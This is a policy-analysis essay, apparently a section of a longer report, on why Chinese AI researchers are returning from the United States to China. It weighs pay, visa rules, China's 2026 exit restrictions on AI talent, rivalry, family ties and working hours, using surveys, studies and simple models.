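China also fears losing secrets and people. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. State-owned companies have long kept senior executives' passports, but it is unusual to control private employees' travel in this way. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says officials choose people for their importance to the country, not only for their rank or employer. Officials have told founders and researchers, as well as executives, that they need approval. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the rules cover.

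In September the agencies extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) stresses that this isn't an outright ban and may not apply to every family. The requirement could still matter a great deal to a returnee with a child at an American university or a spouse who kept a job in California.

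Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, the founders of the AI agent start-up Manus, moved their company from China to Singapore and sold it to Meta for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called them to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. They had not been charged when the Financial Times revealed this, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The Chinese government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Most returning researchers will never be in this position, but the case shows that living abroad gives a Chinese citizen little protection during a visit home.

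A formal rule followed on 31 July, when the State Council published new regulations on leaving and entering the country. They took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans on the article's other grounds last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

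Two lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), point out that the article requires an actual violation, so officials can't use it against someone merely for working in AI. But a violation may be easier to commit than it sounds. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care when an employee leaves to join a foreign competitor. A returnee who later accepted a job at OpenAI would be such an employee.

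The rule could soon cover more AI work. In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but companies would face closer oversight when they license a model abroad or install it on foreign servers. If the controls take effect, an engineer could break them by helping a foreign company run a restricted model.

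China's internet regulator said the exit rules target illegal activity and won't affect ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel. But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without the promised notice, according to *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Most engineers will probably never face a ban, but they can't check in advance whether they will.

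Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and becomes an American automatically loses Chinese nationality, so the article wouldn't cover someone in Lu's position. Older laws still let the authorities stop foreigners from leaving during legal disputes and criminal investigations. A Chinese researcher with a US green card is still a Chinese citizen, so Article 4 applies to them.

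### Why a one-way move needs a better offer

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, quipped in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that returns to China might now be "one way journeys". That possibility should worry Chinese recruiters.

Suppose a researcher is planning for two periods of equal length. The American job is worth 100 per period, counting pay, interesting work and family life. The Beijing job is equally likely to be worth W + 40 or W − 40 per period, so its expected value is W. The researcher can find out which only by working there for the first period.

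If the researcher can return to the American job after a bad start, the move is worth:

W + ½ × (W + 40) + ½ × 100

The first W is the expected value of the first period. In the second, the researcher stays in Beijing if the job is good and goes back to America if it is bad. Staying in America for both periods is worth 200, so the two plans are equally valuable when W is about 87. The researcher can therefore reasonably accept a job that looks up to about 13% worse than the present one, because he or she can leave after one period if it turns out badly and stay for the second if it turns out well.

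If there is no way back, the move is worth:

W + ½ × (W + 40) + ½ × (W − 40) = 2W

W now has to reach 100, so the minimum acceptable offer has risen by 15% even though the job in Beijing hasn't changed. The effect is larger for a riskier job, such as a start-up job whose value might be 80 higher or lower than expected.

| Chance of being able to go back | Minimum offer, if the job may be 40 better or worse | Minimum offer, if the job may be 80 better or worse |
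|---|---|---|
| Certain | 87 | 73 |
| 50% | 94 | 89 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

These figures apply to a researcher who cares only about the average result. Someone who dislikes risk would want more than 100 for a move with no return. So would someone who expects the travel rules to become clearer in a year, because they could wait and decide with better information.

A returnee who wants to work in the United States again needs China's permission to leave and then a US visa or green card. If, for example, the chance of getting each were 70%, and the two were independent, the chance of getting both would be 49%.

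Chinese companies can afford to compensate a few senior recruits for this risk, because an extra 15% is small next to the range of pay that top researchers can negotiate. Money is poorer compensation for someone who wants to attend conferences abroad or see family in California every few months. A returnee who can't leave China also can't threaten to go back to Silicon Valley when asking for a raise, though rival Chinese employers can still make offers.

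The travel list and exit rules could not have done much to reduce the roughly 30 moves that headhunters reported in April, because those moves took place before the list became public and before the rules existed. Chinese officials had already advised leading AI founders and researchers in 2025 to avoid visiting the United States, but that advice was less restrictive than a permit system. Any deterrent effect should appear in moves from the second half of 2026 onward.

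### Who can still move

Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' technology policies at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, expects the rivalry's effects to differ by seniority. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Li argues that elite researchers, founders and executives may still have the contacts and resources to cross borders, while students, mid-career engineers and first-time founders find it harder to move.

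In the United States, a famous researcher can get an O-1 visa and choose among employers, while a new graduate may lose a doctoral place at Purdue without learning why. The pattern in China is closer to the reverse, because officials decide whose travel to restrict by how important the person is. A junior engineer at Alibaba can probably still take a holiday in Japan without asking permission, but the person who leads its model training may not be able to. Top researchers might therefore find it easy to move from San Francisco to Beijing and hard to move back.

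Li's larger worry is that each country will understand the other less well. Papers and published code will still move between the two countries, but management habits, a sense of which experiments are worth trying and a laboratory's informal knowledge spread mostly when people travel. Chinese companies want returnees partly for this knowledge, which will go out of date for those who can no longer visit California.

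The travel limits may also push some young researchers out of China. Bloomberg's report suggests that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose early between staying in China and going abroad. Those who hope to work in both countries have reason to leave while they are still too junior to be on the list, and to think hard before returning.

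## Which driver the evidence favours

If immigration rules cause most returns, most people leaving should be on temporary visas, and researchers with green cards or American passports should seldom go. If pay is the main cause, departures should be highest among senior researchers, whose Chinese offers rose most in 2025. If the speed of Chinese industry is the main cause, roboticists should leave before people who train language models. If rivalry is the main cause, American citizens should leave too, because they can also come under suspicion.

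| Driver | Who should leave | When departures should rise | Likely new job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Senior researchers with little unvested stock | From mid-2025, as Chinese offers rose | Senior post at a large company |
| Immigration rules | New graduates and others without green cards | When permits run out or rules tighten | Whatever is available quickly, in China or elsewhere |
| Industry speed | Roboticists and engineers who work with factories | Gradually | Robotics start-up or manufacturer |
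| Rivalry | Academics with federal grants, including citizens | After investigations or new restrictions | Often a university post |

### Returnees whose circumstances are public

The returnees named by the Financial Times fit the pay explanation better than the other explanations. Three of the four build models and went to large companies, while the fourth, Roger Jiang, works in robotics. According to The Business Times, Zhou Hao led reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) for Google's Gemini before joining Alibaba in January 2026. But the returnees' pay is mostly unknown, and for Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu the bigger job may have mattered as much as the money.

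Famous cases are a biased sample for judging the effect of immigration rules, because well-known researchers can most easily get an O-1 visa or a green card. A graduate who takes a job in Hangzhou after losing the H-1B lottery three times doesn't make the news. Caixin Global's *Western Degrees Lose Their Cachet as Chinese Returnees Face Harsh Job Market* (2025) describes returnees who face stricter American visa rules and a Chinese job market with over 10 million new domestic graduates a year. They go home despite poor prospects, as we would expect if visas were forcing them out. However, the article covers graduates in general, and someone with an AI doctorate has better options.

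Academics give different reasons. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) cites a lack of funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Peking University, was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing his own doctorate, whereas most academics wait eight to ten years. The list also includes Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who joined Tsinghua to lead an AI-driven research centre. Yaghi isn't Chinese, so the chance to run a new centre is a likelier reason for his move than a wish to return home.

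Pay is unlikely to explain why two Apple engineers moved to Chinese universities, which probably did not match Apple's pay. Kim describes both engineers in *Coming Home*, a blog post for the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington. Wang Huanyu left Apple's chip team in December 2024 after three years, and Kong Long had designed wireless chips at Apple for seven. Wang left before Trump returned to office, so the 2025 visa rules cannot have caused his move.

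Lu Wuyuan, the American citizen who left Maryland after a federal investigation, is the clearest case for the rivalry explanation. The evidence on whether secure immigration status makes AI researchers stay is weak. In the Hoover Institution sample, DeepSeek authors who had spent longer in the United States, and so had more time to get a green card, were no less likely to return, but the sample leaves out nearly everyone who stayed.

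Returnees' own explanations can also mislead. Zhu Song-Chun, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved to Beijing in 2020 after 28 years in the United States. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) mentions a popular Chinese article that thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending scientists like him home. According to The Business Times, Zhu told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have had in America, and told state television that he could never forgive himself if he turned away when his country needed him. All of this may be true, but returnees in Beijing gain by sounding patriotic, and few would volunteer a reason such as an expired visa.

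### What had changed by April 2026

Neither the $100,000 H-1B fee nor the weighted lottery can have directly caused most of the 30 moves that the headhunters counted from about April 2025 to April 2026. The fee began on 21 September, so it covered only the last six and a half months. If the moves were spread evenly, about 16 came after the fee began. If each move took three months to arrange, people began arranging only about nine of them after that date. The fee also generally didn't apply to people already in the country. The first weighted lottery took place in March 2026, in the last weeks of the period, and it improved the odds for well-paid researchers.

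The dates rule out the new H-1B rules as the direct cause of most moves, but people could still have left because of rules they expected. In May 2025, near the start of the headhunters' year, the US government announced that it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. By November, *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025), from the technology policy institute ITIF, was warning that high H-1B fees deterred companies from hiring foreign graduates, even though most graduates of American universities were exempt. A researcher who read such warnings might have left because of a fee that no employer would have had to pay.

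Chinese employers also became more attractive at about the same time. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart in January 2025, three months before the headhunters' year began. Pan Zizheng had chosen DeepSeek over staying at Nvidia in 2023, when hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek. After its success, the same choice looked much less risky. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Nikkei Asia that five or ten years earlier, researchers who wanted to do the best AI work had to come to the United States, but by 2025 China offered plenty of it. A Princeton student considering ByteDance gave the same reason. The chance to do frontier research fits the dates better than the H-1B rules do, though it isn't one of the Financial Times's four drivers.

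Most of the other reasons are too old to explain a sudden jump. Around 2018, the South China Morning Post quoted Neil Wang of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, who listed faster-growing salaries, better opportunities, a sense of belonging, an invisible barrier to promotion and Trump's tighter immigration policy. Reasons that have existed for eight years can explain a steady flow of returnees, but not a tenfold rise in placements within a year. Chinese companies' recruiting and pay offers are the best documented of the factors that changed quickly.

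Meta announced its layoffs in April 2026, too late to affect the headhunters' count, which appeared on the 9th of that month. The layoffs may well have increased moves afterwards, particularly among engineers on H-1B visas.

### What students say they will do

The best-known survey of Chinese doctoral students included only about 80 of them. Mint reports that LinkedIn surveyed more than 1,000 doctoral students overseas and that 59% planned to return in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. But the 1,000 responses in LinkedIn's *2025中国留学生归国求职洞察报告* (2025) came from students at every level, and only 8% were from doctoral students. With so few doctoral respondents, sampling error alone means the true share planning to return could be anywhere from 48% to 70%.

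LinkedIn sent the questionnaire to its members in July and August 2025, and people looking for work in China had more reason to answer. The doctoral group was also older and more male than the year before. The share aged 31 to 35 rose from 23% to 51%, and the share of men rose from 61% to 75%. The 21-point rise in plans to return is probably too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the change in who answered.

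The US government's census of new doctorates doesn't contradict this, although about four in five Chinese graduates in it intended to stay in the United States. It covered only people who finished their doctorates there in the year to June 2024, before Trump's second term. LinkedIn's survey also included students in Britain, Germany and Australia, and its respondents could say they were undecided, as 22% of the doctoral students did.

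LinkedIn's survey predates the H-1B fee, so the fee can't explain the rise. US immigration rules also can't explain why students left other countries. Only 8% of returnees in data from the recruitment platform Zhaopin had studied in the United States, compared with 34% in Britain and 22% in Australia, according to VnExpress' *China sees record surge of overseas graduates returning home for high-tech opportunities*.

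The doctoral students' reasons for returning were mostly personal. LinkedIn let them choose several, and 58% chose family, 57% a familiar way of life and 49% culture. Career opportunities came next with 33%, down from 39% a year earlier. Only 5% chose political factors such as international tension, the same as in 2024. But the published list of reasons doesn't include visas, so a student whose permit was about to expire may have chosen family instead.

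Pay isn't on that list either, but 67% of the doctoral students named it when LinkedIn asked what they look for in a job. They may return to China for their family and then choose an employer based on pay. More than half expected to earn over 25,000 yuan a month (about $43,000 a year), up from 39% the year before. Caixin Global's *China's Overseas Graduates Return in Record Numbers as Job Market Shifts* (2026) reports that median salary expectations have fallen among returnees in general. Higher pay is therefore a plausible reason for people with doctorates to return, but a poor explanation for why so many other graduates are returning.

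A survey of Chinese graduate students in the United States gives more support to the idea that Americans are driving them away. Multicultural Insights (2024) collected 1,252 responses in early 2024. The students were roughly split between staying and returning, and at least 60% reported discrimination, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Kim reports that those who had experienced it on campus were 4.6 times as likely to plan a return. Discrimination probably makes some people leave, though students who already want to go home may also be more inclined to notice or report it. Family was still the most common main reason for returning, given by 41% of those who planned to go.

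Multicultural Insights ran its survey in the same year as the census, so the different results must come from who answered and how they were asked. The census covers only people finishing research doctorates, while the survey covered graduate students more broadly, presumably including many master's students, who have invested less time in an American career.

### Studies that try to isolate a cause

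*The impact of permanent residency delays for STEM PhDs* (MacGarvie and Kahn, 2020) gives the best estimate of how green card delays affect whether graduates stay in the United States. It covers Chinese and Indian science graduates after limits on green cards began to cause queues for their countries. Each extra year of delay was associated with a fall of 2.1 percentage points in the share of Chinese graduates who stayed.

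At that rate, a six-year wait would lower the stay rate by about 13 points compared with no wait. But in the year to December 2026, China's EB-1 queue grew by nearly six months and its EB-2 queue by eight months, which would lower the stay rate by only 1.0 and 1.4 points. The green card queue may be an important reason some Chinese researchers leave, but it can't explain why headhunters suddenly placed ten times as many.

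The groups with the longest queues have also been the most likely to stay. *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that about 90% of Chinese and 87% of Indian graduates of 2000 to 2015 were still in the United States in February 2017, compared with 66% of those from other countries. This suggests that jobs and living standards at home matter more than the queue. It doesn't contradict MacGarvie and Kahn, because a Chinese graduate might have been even more likely to stay without the queue. If Chinese careers become as attractive as European ones, the Chinese stay rate could fall a long way without any change in American immigration rules.

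Xie and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the China Initiative. They used the affiliations on 2.3 million scientific papers to count scientists moving back to China, and compared each year with the average for 2005 to 2010. By 2018, returns were four to five times that average among junior scholars and three to four times among experienced ones. By 2021, returns were five to six times the average in every field except the life sciences.

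They conclude that returns sped up after 2018, but this seems true mainly of experienced scholars. At the midpoint of each range, junior returns grew each year by about a third of the original average, both before and after 2018. The yearly increase for experienced scholars rose from about a quarter of the average to two thirds. This is consistent with an effect of the China Initiative, which fell most heavily on established scientists with federal grants. But Chinese research budgets were also growing, and the pandemic disrupted these years. A comparison with Chinese scientists returning from Britain, which had no such programme, would help separate the causes.

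Scientists' destinations also suggest that China itself was becoming more attractive. According to figures in Kim's post, the number of Chinese-descent scientists leaving the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of them going to China rose from 48% to 67%. American hostility alone should also have sent more people to Canada or Singapore. The share going to China had already reached about 55% in 2015, three years before the China Initiative.

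Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Junior faculty and people with federal grants were more likely to consider leaving than others who were equally afraid. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the programme's effect.

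Whether researchers say they are considering leaving the United States is a poor guide to who will go. According to RIETI, *Nature* polled more than 1,600 researchers of all backgrounds in the United States in March 2025, and about 75% said they were considering leaving. But most of the Chinese AI researchers in the Carnegie Endowment sample stayed, even after the China Initiative.

*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) makes a stronger claim than its data allow. It examined 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had started after 2018. It treats this as evidence that tensions with China had damaged the profession, particularly its older members. But it also puts the group's growth at about 10% a year. At that rate the group doubles in a little over seven years, so half of the professors would be recent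 hires even if nobody had left.

### Family, promotion and long hours

China's one-child policy makes family a stronger motive for Chinese researchers than for many other migrants. Kim estimates that the policy produced about 150 million only children between 1980 and 2015. The oldest are now in their forties, and many will have to care for two ageing parents without siblings to help. An engineer in California can't easily do that, especially if a visit home means applying for a new visa.

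This pressure will grow for decades, but it can't have grown tenfold in a year. It better explains why a researcher who leaves California goes to Shanghai instead of Toronto. Safety probably works similarly. A bioengineering graduate told The Wall Street Journal about fears of gun violence, and 13% of LinkedIn's doctoral respondents wanted a safer and more stable society.

Blocked promotion could explain why some people accept lower pay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times as large as Chinese ones, but that racism and stereotypes keep many Chinese staff in America out of senior posts, a barrier known as the "bamboo ceiling". A mid-career researcher who spends their whole salary needs a Chinese offer of about 58% of their American pay to live equally well. An offer of half or a third is too low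 for that, so anyone who accepts one must want something besides money, such as a team to lead. Lee also said that returning academics face bureaucracy and political limits, and that some lose their foreign collaborators.

Working hours are a strong reason not to return. Many Chinese technology companies expect "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. RADII's *International Students Return to China Despite Stagnant Job Market* describes an earlier LinkedIn report in which most Chinese students preferred jobs abroad, partly because of low pay and 996 in China. Among the doctoral students LinkedIn surveyed in 2025, 27% wanted flexible work, up from 7% a year before.

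Long hours can cancel the benefit of China's lower prices. A researcher who earns $400,000 in California and spends it all could live equally well in China on about $230,000. But if the job in China takes 72 hours a week instead of 45, keeping the same take-home pay per hour requires about $400,000. The longer hours alone raise the figure to about $368,000, and China's 45% tax on the extra income accounts for the rest. If the researcher already works 60 hours a week in California, the figure is about $285,000. Leading American labs are known for long hours, so $285,000 is probably closer to the truth for many of their researchers.

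Jeff Li, the former Microsoft employee, felt that his life was better in Beijing, even though he had to get used to 996 and crowded subways. He had been lonely in the Seattle suburbs, where he had to drive 15 minutes to buy anything. An explanation based only on pay and visa rules would miss how much daily life mattered to him.

### Is the American push decisive?

The Financial Times suggested that pressure from the American side "may be" the most decisive factor. This explanation is most convincing for academics. Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University, told Times Higher Education that Trump's science policy had accelerated the departure of Chinese scholars, and that China offered the stable funding America now lacks. The explanation is also reasonable for new graduates who can't get a visa, but less convincing for a senior researcher at Google, who doesn't depend on federal grants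 and can probably get an O-1 visa.

China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners is evidence that no single driver explains the returns. The Straits Times reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years, yet still struggles to attract foreign AI researchers. If high pay and fast industry were enough, more foreigners would come. American immigration rules can't be enough either, since Indian researchers also face long green card queues and China has not attracted them in large numbers. Family, language and a sense of belonging seem to determine whether someone who is unhappy in America or has a good Chinese offer will move to China.

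The drivers probably multiply each other's effects. A researcher moves only if they are willing to consider it and then receive an acceptable offer:

number who move = researchers contacted × share willing to consider it × share of those with an acceptable offer

Suppose headhunters contact 300 people, 10% are willing to talk, and 10% of those get an offer they like, so three people move. If American policy doubles the share willing to talk, six will move. Six will also move if better pay doubles the share who get an offer they like. If both shares double, 12 will move. Each change alone accounts for three of the nine extra moves, and the other three happen only because both changed, so there is no correct way to assign them to pay or to policy.

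A tenfold rise is also easier to explain this way. Placements would go from three to 30 if both shares slightly more than tripled. If headhunters also contacted more people, each of the three numbers would only have to slightly more than double. A moderate increase in American pressure could therefore have a large effect, provided Chinese companies were also searching harder and paying more.

Headhunters see only some of the reasons researchers returned, and immigration lawyers asked the same question would probably have put visas first. Headhunters negotiate salaries, so they know which offer persuaded a candidate. They are less likely to hear about visa problems, because admitting that a work permit is about to expire weakens a candidate's bargaining position. Employers also pay headhunters to find people who already have good jobs, who tend to have the most secure immigration status. A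 new graduate who has run out of time to stay in the country is more likely to apply to employers directly.

Even allowing for this bias, better offers are the most likely reason for the jump in headhunters' placements, if "better" includes a bigger job and a chance to work at the frontier as well as higher pay. Chinese offers improved when placements rose, and they improved for the researchers headhunters place. American policy probably made more researchers willing to consider these offers, but the H-1B changes came too late and affected too few senior researchers to have been the main cause. For new graduates, who rarely appear in headhunters' records, immigration rules may well matter more than pay.
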